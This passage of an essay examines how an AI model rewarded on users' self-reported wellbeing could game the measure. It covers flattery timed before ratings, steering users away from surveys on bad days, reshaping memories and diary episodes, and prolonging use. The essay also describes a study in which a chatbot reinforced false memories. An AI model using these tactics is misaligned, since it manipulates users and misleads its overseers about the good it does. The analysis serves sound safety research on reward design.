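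Those experiments mostly took place in laboratories, where participants have little else to do. Online results are less consistent. Marcusson-Clavertz, Kjell and colleagues, in *Online validation of combined mood induction procedures*, gave 445 people eight minutes of material at their own computers. The happy version showed video clips for the first half, then played music while participants either read cheerful statements or were told to close their eyes and enter the mood. Compared with neutral versions, it raised ratings of words such as "cheerful" and "lively" by 1.35 standard deviations. But the paper also cites a meta-analysis of internet studies that found no support for happiness inductions, and Mageras, McGinn and Quigley (2026), in *Inducing Positive Affect and Orientations to Happiness*, still describe the effects of online inductions as inconsistent and often modest. The 1.35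 figure probably shows what a well-designed procedure can do, and a typical one will have a smaller effect.

An assistant has words rather than film clips, so the closest comparison may be the job interview experiment in *What Makes Us Feel Good or Bad*. Participants received positive or negative feedback from a fictitious expert. The feedback shifted pleasantness ratings by 0.8 standard deviations, equally in both directions, and also changed how participants felt about themselves. Praise for the nurse's patience and dedication is much the same kind of feedback, and she has reason to think that the assistant knows her better than an interviewer would.

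Joseph and colleagues also report that making people feel good reduces their bad feelings. Asking about both and subtracting the negative ratings from the positive ones therefore gives a company little protection against manipulation, because a single compliment can improve both ratings. Joseph and colleagues further report that people react more strongly to negative material than to positive. If this holds in conversation, an assistant rewarded on mood may gain more by avoiding a painful subject than by adding a compliment, which would be bad for a user whose problem is painful to discuss.

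#### The wish to please

Some of these shifts may be demand effects. Participants often guess what a mood experiment is for, and Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of the method. They note that students are more prone to it than other people, and much of the evidence comes from students.

Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues checked for a related problem by measuring each participant's tendency to give socially desirable answers. People with a stronger tendency reported more cheerfulness and less sadness, but the tendency could not explain the effect of the induction. This is reassuring about a general habit of self-presentation, but less so about the wish to please a particular asker. That wish would be weak towards a web form and could be much stronger towards an assistant that has just spent an hour being sympathetic. If that assistant then asks "How are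 you feeling now?", a low number may seem ungrateful.

They also found no significant difference between reading cheerful statements and closing one's eyes and trying to enter the mood. Perhaps people can cheer themselves up on request, or perhaps some reported the mood they had been told to have. A psychologist needs to know which explanation is right, but an assistant trained on the ratings would earn the same reward in either case.

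#### How long a lift lasts

There is less laboratory evidence on how long induced moods last than on how strong they are, and it is mixed. In *Does mood change during a mind wandering task*, participants did two five-minute blocks of a dull, repetitive task after a mood induction. Those given the happy induction felt less positive as the task went on. Boredom may explain part of the fall, but few people go straight from a pleasant chat to something equally pleasant. Gillies (2018), in *Trajectories of the Effects of Sad Mood Induction Procedures (MIPs)*, randomly assigned 401 students to one of three common sad inductions or a neutral one and measured their mood repeatedly afterwards. The results did not support the usual assumption that such procedures produce a sufficiently strong and lasting sad mood.

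By contrast, in *Valence lasts longer than arousal*, people watched pleasant or unpleasant film clips and then did a computer task. Those who had seen the unpleasant clips still felt worse after the task and had frowned more during it. So an induced mood can outlast its cause, at least for the length of a laboratory session. None of these experiments followed people through an ordinary afternoon, and none used a conversation about the participant's own life, which might have longer effects than a film about strangers.

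### Which signals go unanswered

An assistant can also raise an average by changing which moments enter it. People miss signals even when paid to answer. Eisele and colleagues gave their students vouchers worth 40 to 80 euros and told them a minimum response rate applied. In the lightest version of the study, a woman's estimated chance of completing a questionnaire fell from 91% on the first day to 84% on the fourteenth. Lengthening the questionnaire from 30 questions to 60 increased the burden and lowered the response rate.

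More frequent prompts had no clear effect on either. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, however, reports that burden was 0.83 standard deviations higher among people who received more prompts, though they answered nearly as large a share of them (68% against 71%). A company could therefore ask often if it kept each survey short.

The average stays accurate if people miss good and bad moments equally. Eisele and colleagues warn that if people miss beeps more often in certain states, researchers cannot always correct the bias afterwards. Their students missed 2,366 beeps and gave reasons for only 273, leaving nearly nine in ten unexplained. In 70% of the explained cases they had been unable to respond, in 14% the beep had disturbed them, and in 7% they had been too stressed. Stress may account for a larger share of all missed beeps,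 because someone too stressed to answer one beep may not feel like explaining it at the next.

A small imbalance matters more than one might expect. Suppose that the nurse's mood is 6 out of 10 for three-quarters of her waking day and 3 for the rest. Her true average is 5.25. If she answers 80% of the signals in good moments and 40% in bad ones, the average of her answers is

(0.75 × 0.8 × 6 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4) ≈ 5.57

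Her score is 0.32 points too high, although she felt no better at any point in the day. An assistant could produce this error by telling her, after a hard shift, not to bother with the survey tonight. The advice sounds considerate, and a reviewer reading the conversation would probably approve of it.

Sending the signals at random times doesn't prevent this, because the selection occurs when users decide whether to answer. The company would have to check whether users become less likely to respond after difficult conversations, and compare their response rates with those of people who don't use the assistant.

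### Averaging many answers

Averaging more answers from one person reduces noise, as averaging over more users does, but it doesn't remove a constant tendency to choose higher or lower numbers than other people would for the same feeling. Six answers a day for two weeks make 84. If the noise in one answer has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1.5 ÷ √84, or about 0.16 points, but a habit of answering half a point too high still raises the average by half a point.

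Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, cites this problem as one reason experience sampling may not have the advantage over general questions that its supporters expect. The problem matters more when an assistant is present, because the assistant can teach users habits. If it responds to every high rating with delight and every low one with a worried follow-up question, the user has a reason to choose high numbers.

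#### Higher first answers

Repeated asking can also lower the anxiety people report, which could make an assistant look helpful when it has done nothing. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2017), in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, studied law graduates about to take the bar exam and their partners. Most couples filled in diaries twice a day from five weeks before the exam until a week after it. The researchers randomly assigned the others to start two weeks before the exam, the day before it or a week after it. A week after the exam, most graduates were on holiday, yet those answering for the first time rated their morning anxiety 0.84 standard deviations higher than those who had been answering for six weeks.

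Exam stress cannot explain that gap, because everyone had taken the exam at the same time. Shrout and colleagues conclude that first answers are too high and later ones are closer to the truth. Across the study, the median effect was 0.54 standard deviations for negative feelings and physical symptoms, but 0.07 for positive feelings. They tested whether the effect arises because people treat a series of questionnaires as a conversation and leave out what they have already said, and found no support for this explanation.

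If a company starts surveying users on the day they install its assistant, their reported anxiety may fall within days for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The company can correct for this with a comparison group of people who don't use the assistant but answer the same questions on the same schedule.

Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. *Bias in Self Reports* (2022) discusses rival explanations, including that anxious people may be more likely to join a study and then recover, or may drop out and leave calmer people behind. But it takes the randomised experiments as evidence of a real upward bias in first answers. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect*, however, found little evidence of a consistent bias in a coordinated analysis of seven studies, and *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary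 assessment* found no initial elevation. A company with many users can easily include a comparison group, so it makes sense to do so without waiting for the dispute to end.

#### How repetition changes the question

Lucas also argues that asking the same question repeatedly can change how people interpret it. In his 2011 study with Baird, people described their personality in particular situations, and those who did this for several situations reported larger differences between them than people who each described only one. Lucas suggests that experience sampling may likewise lead respondents to think they should emphasise what changes from moment to moment. A user who rates her mood before and after every chat could easily conclude that the company wants to know what difference the chat made, and exaggerate it.

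*Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other changes that can occur as people answer repeated questionnaires. In one survey of 706 American adults, people took 32% less time to answer by the end of a week. In another study, the share of suspiciously fast responses rose from 3% to 8% over 49 questionnaires. People may answer faster only because they have had practice, but if they are answering carelessly, their responses carry little information about mood.

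Stone and colleagues also describe research in which people who answered anxiety questions repeatedly came to apply a stricter standard before calling themselves anxious, a change known as scale recalibration. Their reported anxiety would then fall even if they felt the same. Some treatments may also cause recalibration through the way they teach patients to think about symptoms. An assistant that discusses a user's feelings every evening has many chances to do the same. If it often describes what severe anxiety is like, the user may start to reserve the higher numbers for that.

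### Twenty minutes in a sixteen-hour day

The evidence so far, which mostly concerns ratings given soon after someone has tried to change the rater's mood, suggests that momentary affect is a poor choice of reward. But a company that samples the whole day gets a very different number.

The ten-minute glow after praise, in the earlier example, added almost nothing to the nurse's average for the day. A longer chat does only slightly better. If it lasts 20 minutes, or 1/48 of her waking day, and lifts her mood by 1.5 points until it ends, her daily average rises by

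1.5 × 20 ÷ 960 ≈ 0.03

On average, one in 48 randomly timed signals will reach her during the chat, so her mean rating will rise by 0.03, whereas a rating taken at the end of the chat will be higher by the full 1.5.

Suppose the assistant helps her settle the conflict with her ward manager, and this makes each of her eight hours on the ward 0.3 points more pleasant. Her average on a working day rises by 0.3 × 8 ÷ 16, or 0.15 points, about five times the increase from the pleasant chat. Random sampling would therefore reward the help more than the praise, while a rating at the end of the chat does the reverse.

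A large company has enough users to detect the chat's effect even when it is diluted in a daily average. If users' daily averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, a trial would need about 16,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03. Users are protected because flattery raises their daily average so little that almost any real improvement in their days raises it more.

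#### When dilution fails

The calculation assumed that the lift stops with the chat. If it fades gradually instead, let *A* be its size, *c* the length of the chat, *h* the time in which the remaining lift halves and *T* the length of the waking day. As long as most of the lift has faded by bedtime,

rise in daily average ≈ *A* × (*c* + 1.44 × *h*) ÷ *T*

If the lift halves every ten minutes, the nurse's average rises by 0.05, which is still very little. If it halves every two hours, a morning chat raises the average by 0.30. The experiments on induced moods make ten minutes more plausible than two hours, but they did not test a conversation that relieves a personal worry. Only trials with real chatbots can settle how long the lift lasts. A lasting lift is also less of a problem than a brief one, since several better hours are a benefit on most views of wellbeing.

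Long use has a similar effect. Someone who spends four hours a day with a companion chatbot, and feels 1.5 points better during those hours, has a daily average 0.38 points higher. As with the companion user who stopped seeing his friends, we can't tell from the ratings whether he would have felt as good without the chatbot. An assistant rewarded on sampled mood could also raise the average by keeping people talking for longer, and the reward would encourage this even if each hour was no more pleasant than the last.

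Dilution also fails when the prompts no longer sample the day at random. If three of six daily prompts appear in the assistant's app during chats and the other three come at random times, the measured rise is 0.77, although the true rise is still 0.03. A designer could introduce this error by accident, for instance by delaying a prompt until the user next opens the app, to avoid disturbing her at work.

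| Arrangement | Rise in measured score |
|---|---|
| 20-minute chat, random prompts, lift ends with the chat | 0.03 |
| Same, lift halves every ten minutes | 0.05 |
| Same, lift halves every two hours | 0.30 |
| Four hours of use a day, random prompts | 0.38 |
| 20-minute chat, half the prompts during chats | 0.77 |
| One rating at the end of the chat | 1.50 |

A company could report any of these numbers as "experienced wellbeing". The term covers both a rating at the end of a chat, which is probably the easiest of all the measures to shift, and a randomly sampled daily average, which is one of the harder ones. Day reconstruction also weights feelings by time, so it has some of the same protection against manipulation, although it relies on memory.

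To keep the protection, a company would need separate software to choose the times, and would need to hide the schedule and the answers from the assistant. It would also need to watch for users who stop answering on bad days. Even with these measures, the assistant could still take up more of users' time or teach them to choose higher numbers.

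## Day reconstruction: memory as the weak point

In day reconstruction, people rate yesterday's feelings from memory. An assistant could influence those ratings by talking with the user between the events and the questionnaire, while she is still deciding how the day went. It can't raise them by cheering her up just before a prompt, because she isn't prompted during the day.

### From diary to score

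Kahneman et al. (2004), in *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience*, introduced the method with the working women in Texas mentioned earlier and focused on the 909 who had worked on the day they described. The researchers asked them to picture the day as "scenes or episodes in a film" and to give each episode a short name, such as "at lunch with B". The questionnaire that followed listed 16 activities and 12 feelings. On average the women described 14.1 episodes of about an hour each, and the exercise took 45 to 75 minutes.

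Respondents fill in the diary first because it is supposed to bring back particular memories before anyone asks about feelings. There is some evidence that it does. When earlier researchers asked people how much they enjoyed various activities in general, time with their children ranked highest. In the Texan women's reconstructions, looking after children ranked only just above housework, working and commuting. Kahneman et al. suggest that people answer the general question from a belief ("I enjoy my kids") but answer the questions after the diary from what happened ("they were a pain last night").

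Researchers usually turn the ratings into one of two scores. Net affect is the average of the positive feelings minus the average of the negative ones, weighted by the length of each episode. The U-index is the share of time in which the strongest feeling was unpleasant:

U-index = (total length of episodes whose highest-rated feeling is negative) ÷ (total time)

Here is a short invented day for the nurse, with four feelings instead of twelve.

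| Episode | Hours | Happy | Enjoying myself | Frustrated | Worried | Net affect | Strongest feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Unpleasant |
| Ward, morning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Pleasant |
| Ward, afternoon | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Unpleasant |
| Talking to the assistant | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Pleasant |
| Dinner with friends | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Pleasant |

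Her net affect for the day is (1×0 + 4×3 + 4×0 + 1×2 + 2×5) ÷ 12, which is 2.0. Her U-index is (1 + 4) ÷ 12, or about 42%.

One clear advantage of the U-index is that it doesn't change when someone scales all their ratings up or down. If the nurse were more reserved and halved every rating, her net affect would halve too, but her U-index would still be 42%, because it depends only on which of her feelings was strongest. An assistant would therefore gain nothing on the U-index by teaching her to use bigger or smaller numbers for everything, though it could still gain by teaching her to use bigger numbers only for pleasant feelings.

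The drawback of the U-index is that it moves in jumps. Suppose the nurse comes to remember her worry that afternoon as 1 instead of 3. Her net affect rises only from 2.0 to 2.33, but her U-index falls from 42% to 8% because the afternoon now counts as pleasant. Even a large improvement has no effect on the index if it doesn't change which feeling was strongest.

These jumps may be one reason the U-index is less stable than net affect. Miret, Caballero and colleagues (2012), in *Validation of a Measure of Subjective Well-Being*, interviewed 1,560 adults in and around Jodhpur, India, twice, a week apart. By the usual standards, agreement between the two interviews was moderate for net affect and only fair for the U-index, though some of the disagreement must come from real differences between the two weeks. The first interview used a short form that took about 16 minutes instead of 30, because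 most participants reconstructed only part of the day. Ayuso-Mateos, Miret and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience*, used the same short form with 47,222 adults in seven countries, so the length of the original questionnaire need not stop a company from using the method.

### Better at ranking people than at ranking hours

Kahneman et al. designed day reconstruction to reproduce what experience sampling would have recorded. To check it, they compared the Texan women with 179 people in stressful jobs in New York who had answered prompts during the day. Hour by hour, the two groups' average tiredness and bad mood followed very similar curves. Tiredness fell from the morning and then rose again. Most people would guess that it only builds up, so the women can hardly have produced that curve from general beliefs about being tired.

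But these were different people on different days. The comparison couldn't show whether any one woman had remembered her own four o'clock correctly.

Lucas, Wallsworth and colleagues (2020), in *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method*, tested this by using both methods to measure the same moments in the same people. Agreement between the methods about which people felt better than others varied from one situation to another, though Miret and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found correlations between 0.58 and 0.90. The methods' agreement about which moments were better or worse for the same person was "quite low".

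As an example of low agreement, suppose the nurse's reconstructions correlate at 0.35 with her answers to the prompts. If her answers put her mood in one hour a standard deviation above her usual level, her reconstruction would, on average, put it only 0.35 standard deviations above.

A method can rank people more accurately than it ranks the hours in each person's day if respondents partly answer from what they know about themselves. A cheerful woman who has forgotten how she felt at four o'clock will probably report feeling cheerful, which will often be wrong for that hour but roughly right for her average. Habits in using the scale may also make the two methods' rankings of people agree, since someone who likes high numbers will choose them on both questionnaires. Some of the disagreement within people comes from experience sampling, because a single prompt catches one moment of an episode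 that may have lasted two hours.

Day reconstruction is better at recording which users are cheerful than at recording whether this evening's conversation left the nurse better off than another reply would have, which is the difference a reward signal has to capture. If the errors were random, a company could compensate by collecting more answers. With the assumed correlation of 0.35, it would need about eight times as many (1 ÷ 0.35²) to detect the same effect on an hour's mood, which would be expensive but possible.

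*A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method* reports that day reconstruction and experience sampling agree closely on how pleasant situations are on average, so the mean rating of "talking to the assistant" over many users might be about right in an ordinary survey. But its two studies also found preliminary evidence that people's expectations of how pleasant a situation is influence day reconstruction more than experience sampling. Averaging over many users doesn't remove this influence if the assistant has given them all the same expectation. A chatbot that regularly tells people how good their talks are could raise the reconstructed rating of those talks without making them more pleasant.

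### What fills the gaps

Robinson and Clore's review of research on how people report emotion, *Belief and feeling* (2002), explains how expectations can enter reports of remembered feelings. An emotion belongs to a particular moment and context, whereas a belief about one's emotions is general knowledge, like knowing that holidays are fun. *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion* (Robinson and Barrett, 2009) points out that people describing their feelings can draw on several kinds of knowledge, including general beliefs about themselves. Someone answering "How happy do you feel right now?" is experiencing the feeling as she answers. A day later she has to remember it, and if she can't, she can use a belief instead.

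An assistant can therefore influence the reconstructed score in a way it can't influence a momentary rating, by changing the beliefs people draw on when they recall their day. If it tells the nurse every week that she copes well under pressure, she may rely on that belief when she tries to recall a hectic afternoon. Even if the remark is true in general, it could lead her to misremember that afternoon.

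#### Endings

Some moments also count more than others in memory. In the cold-water experiment described earlier, people preferred to repeat the longer trial because it ended less badly. Redelmeier et al. (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the same idea on 682 hospital outpatients, hoping that those who remembered the procedure as milder would be more willing to return for the next one. For a randomly chosen half, the doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end. This made the examination longer but its last moments less painful, and those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant.

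Day reconstruction deals with half of this problem. People may neglect how long an experience lasted, but the method uses start and end times to weight each episode by its length, so a long dull shift counts for more than a short dinner, regardless of how the respondent feels about it. She still gives a single rating for an episode that may last an hour or more, and the method doesn't correct that rating for the influence of a strong finish.

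Suppose the nurse spends the first 50 minutes of her hour with the assistant going over the trouble with her manager, and her enjoyment is 2. For the last ten minutes the assistant praises her, and her enjoyment is 5. Her true average for the hour is 2.5, but if she remembered the hour only by its most intense moment and its end, she would write 5. Compared with an hour at 2 throughout, the praise adds about 0.04 to the true average of her 12-hour day, and random prompts would on average record that amount. Her reconstruction would record an increase of 0.25, six times as much. People don't follow this rule so exactly, and much of the evidence for it concerns pain, but any tendency in this direction weakens the protection that comes from a chat being a small part of the day.

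### Chatbots that change what people remember

An assistant can shape the end of its own conversations, and it might also change how the user remembers the parts of her day when she wasn't using it. The closest evidence comes from experiments on false memories, meaning memories of events that never happened or happened differently.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery. One group went straight on to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera at the spot where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot. Some people answered in an online survey, some to a chatbot that only read out the script,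 and some to a chatbot built on a large language model. The researchers had instructed this last chatbot to agree with and reinforce every answer. When someone accepted that the robbers had come by car, it told them they were correct, elaborated on what the camera had probably recorded and praised their attention to detail.

The table gives the share of the five planted details that people in each group misremembered.

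| | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The agreeing chatbot led to significantly more false memories than the scripted chatbot or the survey, although all three asked the same questions. The scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ significantly, so the increase came from the agreeing chatbot's responses rather than from talking to a machine. A conversation of ten to twenty minutes was enough to produce it. People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the comparison group, which had seen no misleading questions, and they were still more confident a week later. By then the gap in error rates between these two groups had narrowed from about 26 percentage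 points to 16, because the comparison group had begun to make more mistakes.

This chatbot was instructed to agree, so the experiment shows that such a system can alter memories but doesn't measure how often ordinary assistants do. But users tend to approve of agreement and encouragement, so an assistant trained on approval could acquire both habits without anyone intending to alter a memory.

In a second experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some did nothing further, while others read an honest or misleading summary or discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary produced more false memories than no intervention, and the misleading chatbot produced significantly more than the misleading summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*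 notes that the study tested only immediate recall and that the article had no particular personal relevance to participants.

Older research found that people can also form false memories of their own lives, not only of an article. Chan and colleagues cite a combined analysis of eight studies with 423 participants, in which researchers tried to implant a memory of a past event that never happened to the participant. About 30% came to remember it. The figure rose to 46% when the suggestion included details about the participant, asked them to imagine the event and came without a photograph of it. An assistant that has talked with someone for months has many personal details it could include.

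#### Facts and feelings

These experiments all tested memory for facts: whether there was a car, what an article said, whether a childhood event took place. Day reconstruction relies on memory for feelings, which none of the chatbot experiments measured. The colonoscopy trial measured a remembered feeling, but the doctors changed the procedure, not the conversation about it afterwards. Together, these studies make it plausible that a chatbot could change how people remember feeling, but they don't show that it can.

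Memories of feelings may be easier to change than memories of events. Watching the video would settle any argument about the car, but nothing can settle whether the nurse's worry yesterday afternoon was a 3 or a 1. The assistant also wouldn't have to say anything false. It could say, "It sounds as though you had that under control," and let her conclude that she hadn't been very worried. But she may remember a strong fear well, and she may resist being told how she felt more than she would resist being told a detail about a stranger's robbery.

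A company could test this with a fairly simple experiment. Participants would rate their mood at random moments during the day. In the evening, half would talk with the assistant about their day and half about something unrelated, and the next morning everyone would reconstruct the day. The conversation couldn't affect the mood ratings, because participants would already have given them. If the group that discussed the day then remembered it as better than they had rated it at the time, and the other group did not, the assistant would have changed only how they remembered the day.

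### When the assistant keeps the diary

Filling in a diary is tedious, and an assistant could do most of it. The assistant may already have a record of when the nurse's shift ended and whom she met for dinner. It could draft yesterday's episodes and leave only the ratings for her to fill in. Its times might well be more accurate than hers.

The women in Kahneman et al.'s study wrote diaries to help themselves remember, and could be as frank as they liked because they didn't have to hand them in. If an assistant drafted the diary, the system whose reward depends on the user's ratings would write the text she reads just before giving them.

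It could influence her without recording anything false, first through how it divides the day into episodes. Suppose the draft combines the nurse's morning and afternoon into one episode, "On the ward, 8 hours", and she rates it at the average of the two halves. Happiness and enjoyment are then 3, frustration 1 and worry 2. Her net affect for the day is still 2.0. But the strongest feeling in the combined episode is pleasant, so four hours of mostly worried time no longer count toward the U-index, which falls from 42% to 8%. An assistant rewarded on the U-index could learn to combine bad hours with longer good ones while keeping each diary plausible.

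The name of an episode also affects what people recall. "Argued with the ward manager" and "Sorted out next month's rota" might describe the same half hour, but each will bring different moments to mind. The photographs that an app puts beside an entry might have a similar effect. In an experiment described by the MIT Media Lab, people saw some images and later saw versions that AI had edited. The strongest treatment, AI-generated videos made from edited images, led to 2.05 times as many false recollections as the unedited images did. The researchers mention "therapeutic memory reframing" as a possible use. A patient might well want that from a therapist, but if the system that reframes her memories is also rewarded based on what she remembers, we can't tell from her ratings whether the therapy improved anything else.

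A safer arrangement would let the assistant record times and places, and leave the user to divide the day into episodes and name them in her own words. Separate software could collect her ratings before she next talks to the assistant. But people often talk over their day in the evening, and if she does so with the assistant, it could still change what she remembers when she gives her ratings the next day. To detect such changes, the company would also have to ask some users at random times how they feel, and compare their reconstructions with what they reported at the time.

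## Life evaluations: mood, question order and the meaning of the scale

In day reconstruction, people recall one day. A life evaluation covers thousands of days, but people answer in seconds, so they can't be reviewing each day. If they base the answer on a few thoughts, an assistant might raise their rating by supplying those thoughts.

*Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (1999), by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack, gives the best-known argument that people do this. It argues that people have no stored judgment of their lives to recall. When asked, they consider what comes to mind first and stop once they feel sure enough to answer. Some things come to mind because a person thinks about them constantly, such as an ongoing divorce, and others only because something has just reminded her of them, such as the previous survey question.

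Reminding someone of a happy event can raise or lower her rating of her life. The rating goes up if she counts the event as part of her present life, which psychologists call assimilation, and goes down if she compares her present life with it, which they call contrast. In a 1985 experiment, Strack, Schwarz and Gschneidinger asked people to recall three good or three bad events before rating their happiness and satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 11. The averages were as follows.

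| Events recalled | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Recent | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| At least five years earlier | 7.5 | 8.5 |

If these results hold generally, an assistant rewarded on life evaluations could learn to bring up last week's successes and the troubles of ten years ago. Both topics would sound natural in a supportive conversation. But the experiment belongs to a body of research whose effects have mostly shrunk in larger replications.

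### Current mood

Schwarz and Strack also proposed that people save effort by relying on their mood, so someone who feels good concludes her life is going well. The main evidence came from two studies that Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983. In one, participants wrote about a pleasant or unpleasant event in their lives. In the other, the researchers contacted people on days with good or bad weather. They presented the life satisfaction question as part of an unrelated task. People in the pleasant conditions reported much higher satisfaction, by about one standard deviation.

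In some conditions, Schwarz and Clore drew attention to the likely cause of the mood, and the difference in satisfaction disappeared. They took this to mean that people had been treating their mood as evidence about their lives, and stopped when they saw that something else had caused it.

Each condition had only about 14 people. With two groups of that size, a difference has to reach nearly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant by the usual test. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects will be large even when the true effect is small or absent.

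Lucas gives the size of the published effects on life satisfaction as another reason for doubt. A mood induction can affect satisfaction only by changing mood, and mood is only one influence on satisfaction, so satisfaction should change less than mood does. Yet the published effects on satisfaction were typically between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations, at least as large as the effects of such inductions on mood itself.

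Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine replications with samples five to ten times as large as the originals, and most of the effects were not significant. Lucas puts the combined estimate at around 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original average, and in 2021 he gave lower figures of 0.09 and 0.11 for the two main outcomes. Lucas and Lawless (2013) also found almost no effect of weather when they compared about a million US residents' answers with the weather at the time. A grey sky may barely change how most people feel, so this finding alone would not rule out an influence of mood, but the replications also included stronger ways of changing mood.

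Ordinary changes in mood also seem to have little effect on life evaluations. In a three-month study by Eid and Diener, which Lucas describes, people's moods fluctuated considerably while their life satisfaction did not. Deaton (2012), in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of America*, analysed about a million Gallup interviews and found that Americans reported more happiness and less stress at weekends, but their average ladder score hardly varied over the week. Deaton suggests that the ladder may be less affected by mood than a life satisfaction question, because the word "satisfaction" prompts people to report how they feel.

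These results let us roughly estimate how much mood affects a life evaluation. Mood inductions change mood by about 1.3 standard deviations on average. If they change life satisfaction by 0.15 standard deviations, then satisfaction changes by about 0.11 standard deviations for each standard deviation of mood. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points for mood and 2 for the ladder, each extra point of mood adds about 0.15 points to the ladder score, or about 0.1 if Lucas's later figures are right. The weight of 0.1 we guessed in the nurse's example was therefore reasonable. A compliment that raises her mood by 1.5 points would add about 0.2 points to her ladder score if she answered immediately, and nothing once the mood had passed.

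The estimate combines different sets of experiments, so it could easily be off by half. But if the effect were as large as the 1983 studies found, the weight would be about 1, and compliments would raise a life evaluation nearly as easily as they raise a mood rating.

Other considered self-reports seem similarly resistant to mood. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes experiments in which researchers put people in good or bad moods, then asked about their working conditions, health and personality. The answers changed little or not at all. Mood may have affected a few answers, including those about job satisfaction, but the researchers ran so many tests that some of these effects could be due to chance.

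### The question before

Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988) asked students how satisfied they were with life and how often they went on dates. When the general question came first, the answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. A second comparison in the same research gave 0.16 and 0.55. Students apparently did not normally consider dating when they judged their lives, but relied on it heavily after being asked about it.

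A study of marriage by Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) varied the wording as well as the order.

| What people answered before or with the general question | Correlation between marital and life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| General question first | 0.32 |
| Marriage question first | 0.67 |
| Questions on job, leisure and marriage first | 0.46 |
| Marriage question first, with an introduction covering both questions | 0.18 |
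| Marriage question first, then satisfaction with life "aside from your marriage" | 0.20 |

Schwarz and Strack explain the drop to 0.18 by people's habit of not repeating themselves in conversation. If one introduction covers both questions, a respondent who has already described her marriage assumes the next question is about the rest of her life. The correlation is almost the same when the question explicitly excludes marriage.

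People who talk to an assistant before rating their lives might also leave out what they have just discussed. Suppose the nurse has spent an hour describing the conflict with her manager, and the assistant then asks how satisfied she is with her life these days. She may think the question excludes the conflict. Because people often bring their problems to assistants, such omissions would tend to raise their ratings, even if the assistant didn't intend this and hadn't helped with anything. In diary studies, Shrout and colleagues found no sign that people leave out what they have already reported, so this risk may be small. A company can avoid most of it by having separate software ask the question on another day.

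Later researchers found much weaker order effects. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi (2005) reported a correlation of 0.32 between satisfaction with one area of life and satisfaction with life as a whole when the general question came first, and 0.40 when it came second. Shared variation therefore rose from about 10% to 16%, compared with a rise from about 1% to 44% among the students. Lucas summarises their argument that order should matter little. People usually have health and close relationships in mind anyway, so a question about them adds little. They seldom think about local public transport, but they don't consider it relevant to how their lives are going, so mentioning it should not change their judgement either.

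Schimmack has been harsher on his blog, Replication Index. *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"* argues that only studies by Strack have found very strong order effects, that their samples were small, and that the 1999 chapter presented them as typical. Schimmack is a party to the dispute, and the numbers support the narrower claim that the famous examples are unusual, but not the charge that Schwarz and Strack hid contrary evidence.

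#### Schwarz and Strack's side

The 1999 chapter came out before the replications, but it contains part of a reply to them. Schwarz and Strack wrote that a preceding question should matter only if it brings up something not already on the respondent's mind. A person in the middle of a divorce will think about her marriage whatever order the questions come in. They also expected weaker effects when other thoughts compete for attention, as when the marriage question came with questions about work and leisure.

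They could add that small averages may hide large effects. If some respondents treat a reminder as part of their lives and others treat it as a standard of comparison, their answers move in opposite directions and partly cancel. An average over many surveys might also combine some that used a joint introduction with others that didn't. This argument is fair when applied to Schimmack and Oishi's meta-analysis, but weaker against direct replications, which try to recreate the conditions that produced the original effect. It also makes the theory harder to test, because if a rise, a fall or no change can all be explained afterwards, a result supports the theory only if it was predicted in advance.

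Schwarz and Strack pointed out that when interviewers asked the same question twice within an hour, the two answers never correlated above 0.60. Lucas, Freedman and Cornman later found a similar correlation, 0.62, but also had respondents' answers from earlier years. Ratings from the start and the end of the hour correlated equally well with those earlier answers, at between 0.40 and 0.50. If the questions in between had made people think about irrelevant matters, the second rating should have matched less well. Much of the disagreement between the two ratings therefore seems to be ordinary noise, which an assistant can't exploit.

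The handbook chapter *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* takes a middle position, in which reminders may influence people's judgements but people also draw on more stable information. This fits the evidence better than either extreme. People probably form the answer when asked, but mostly from the same information each time.

#### Reminders chosen for each user

An assistant could use an order effect to raise its users' life evaluations even if the effect hardly matters in a survey. When a survey mentions marriage to everyone before asking them to rate their lives, people with good marriages give slightly higher ratings and people with bad ones slightly lower, so the average may not change. An assistant that knows its users can remind each of them of whatever is going well.

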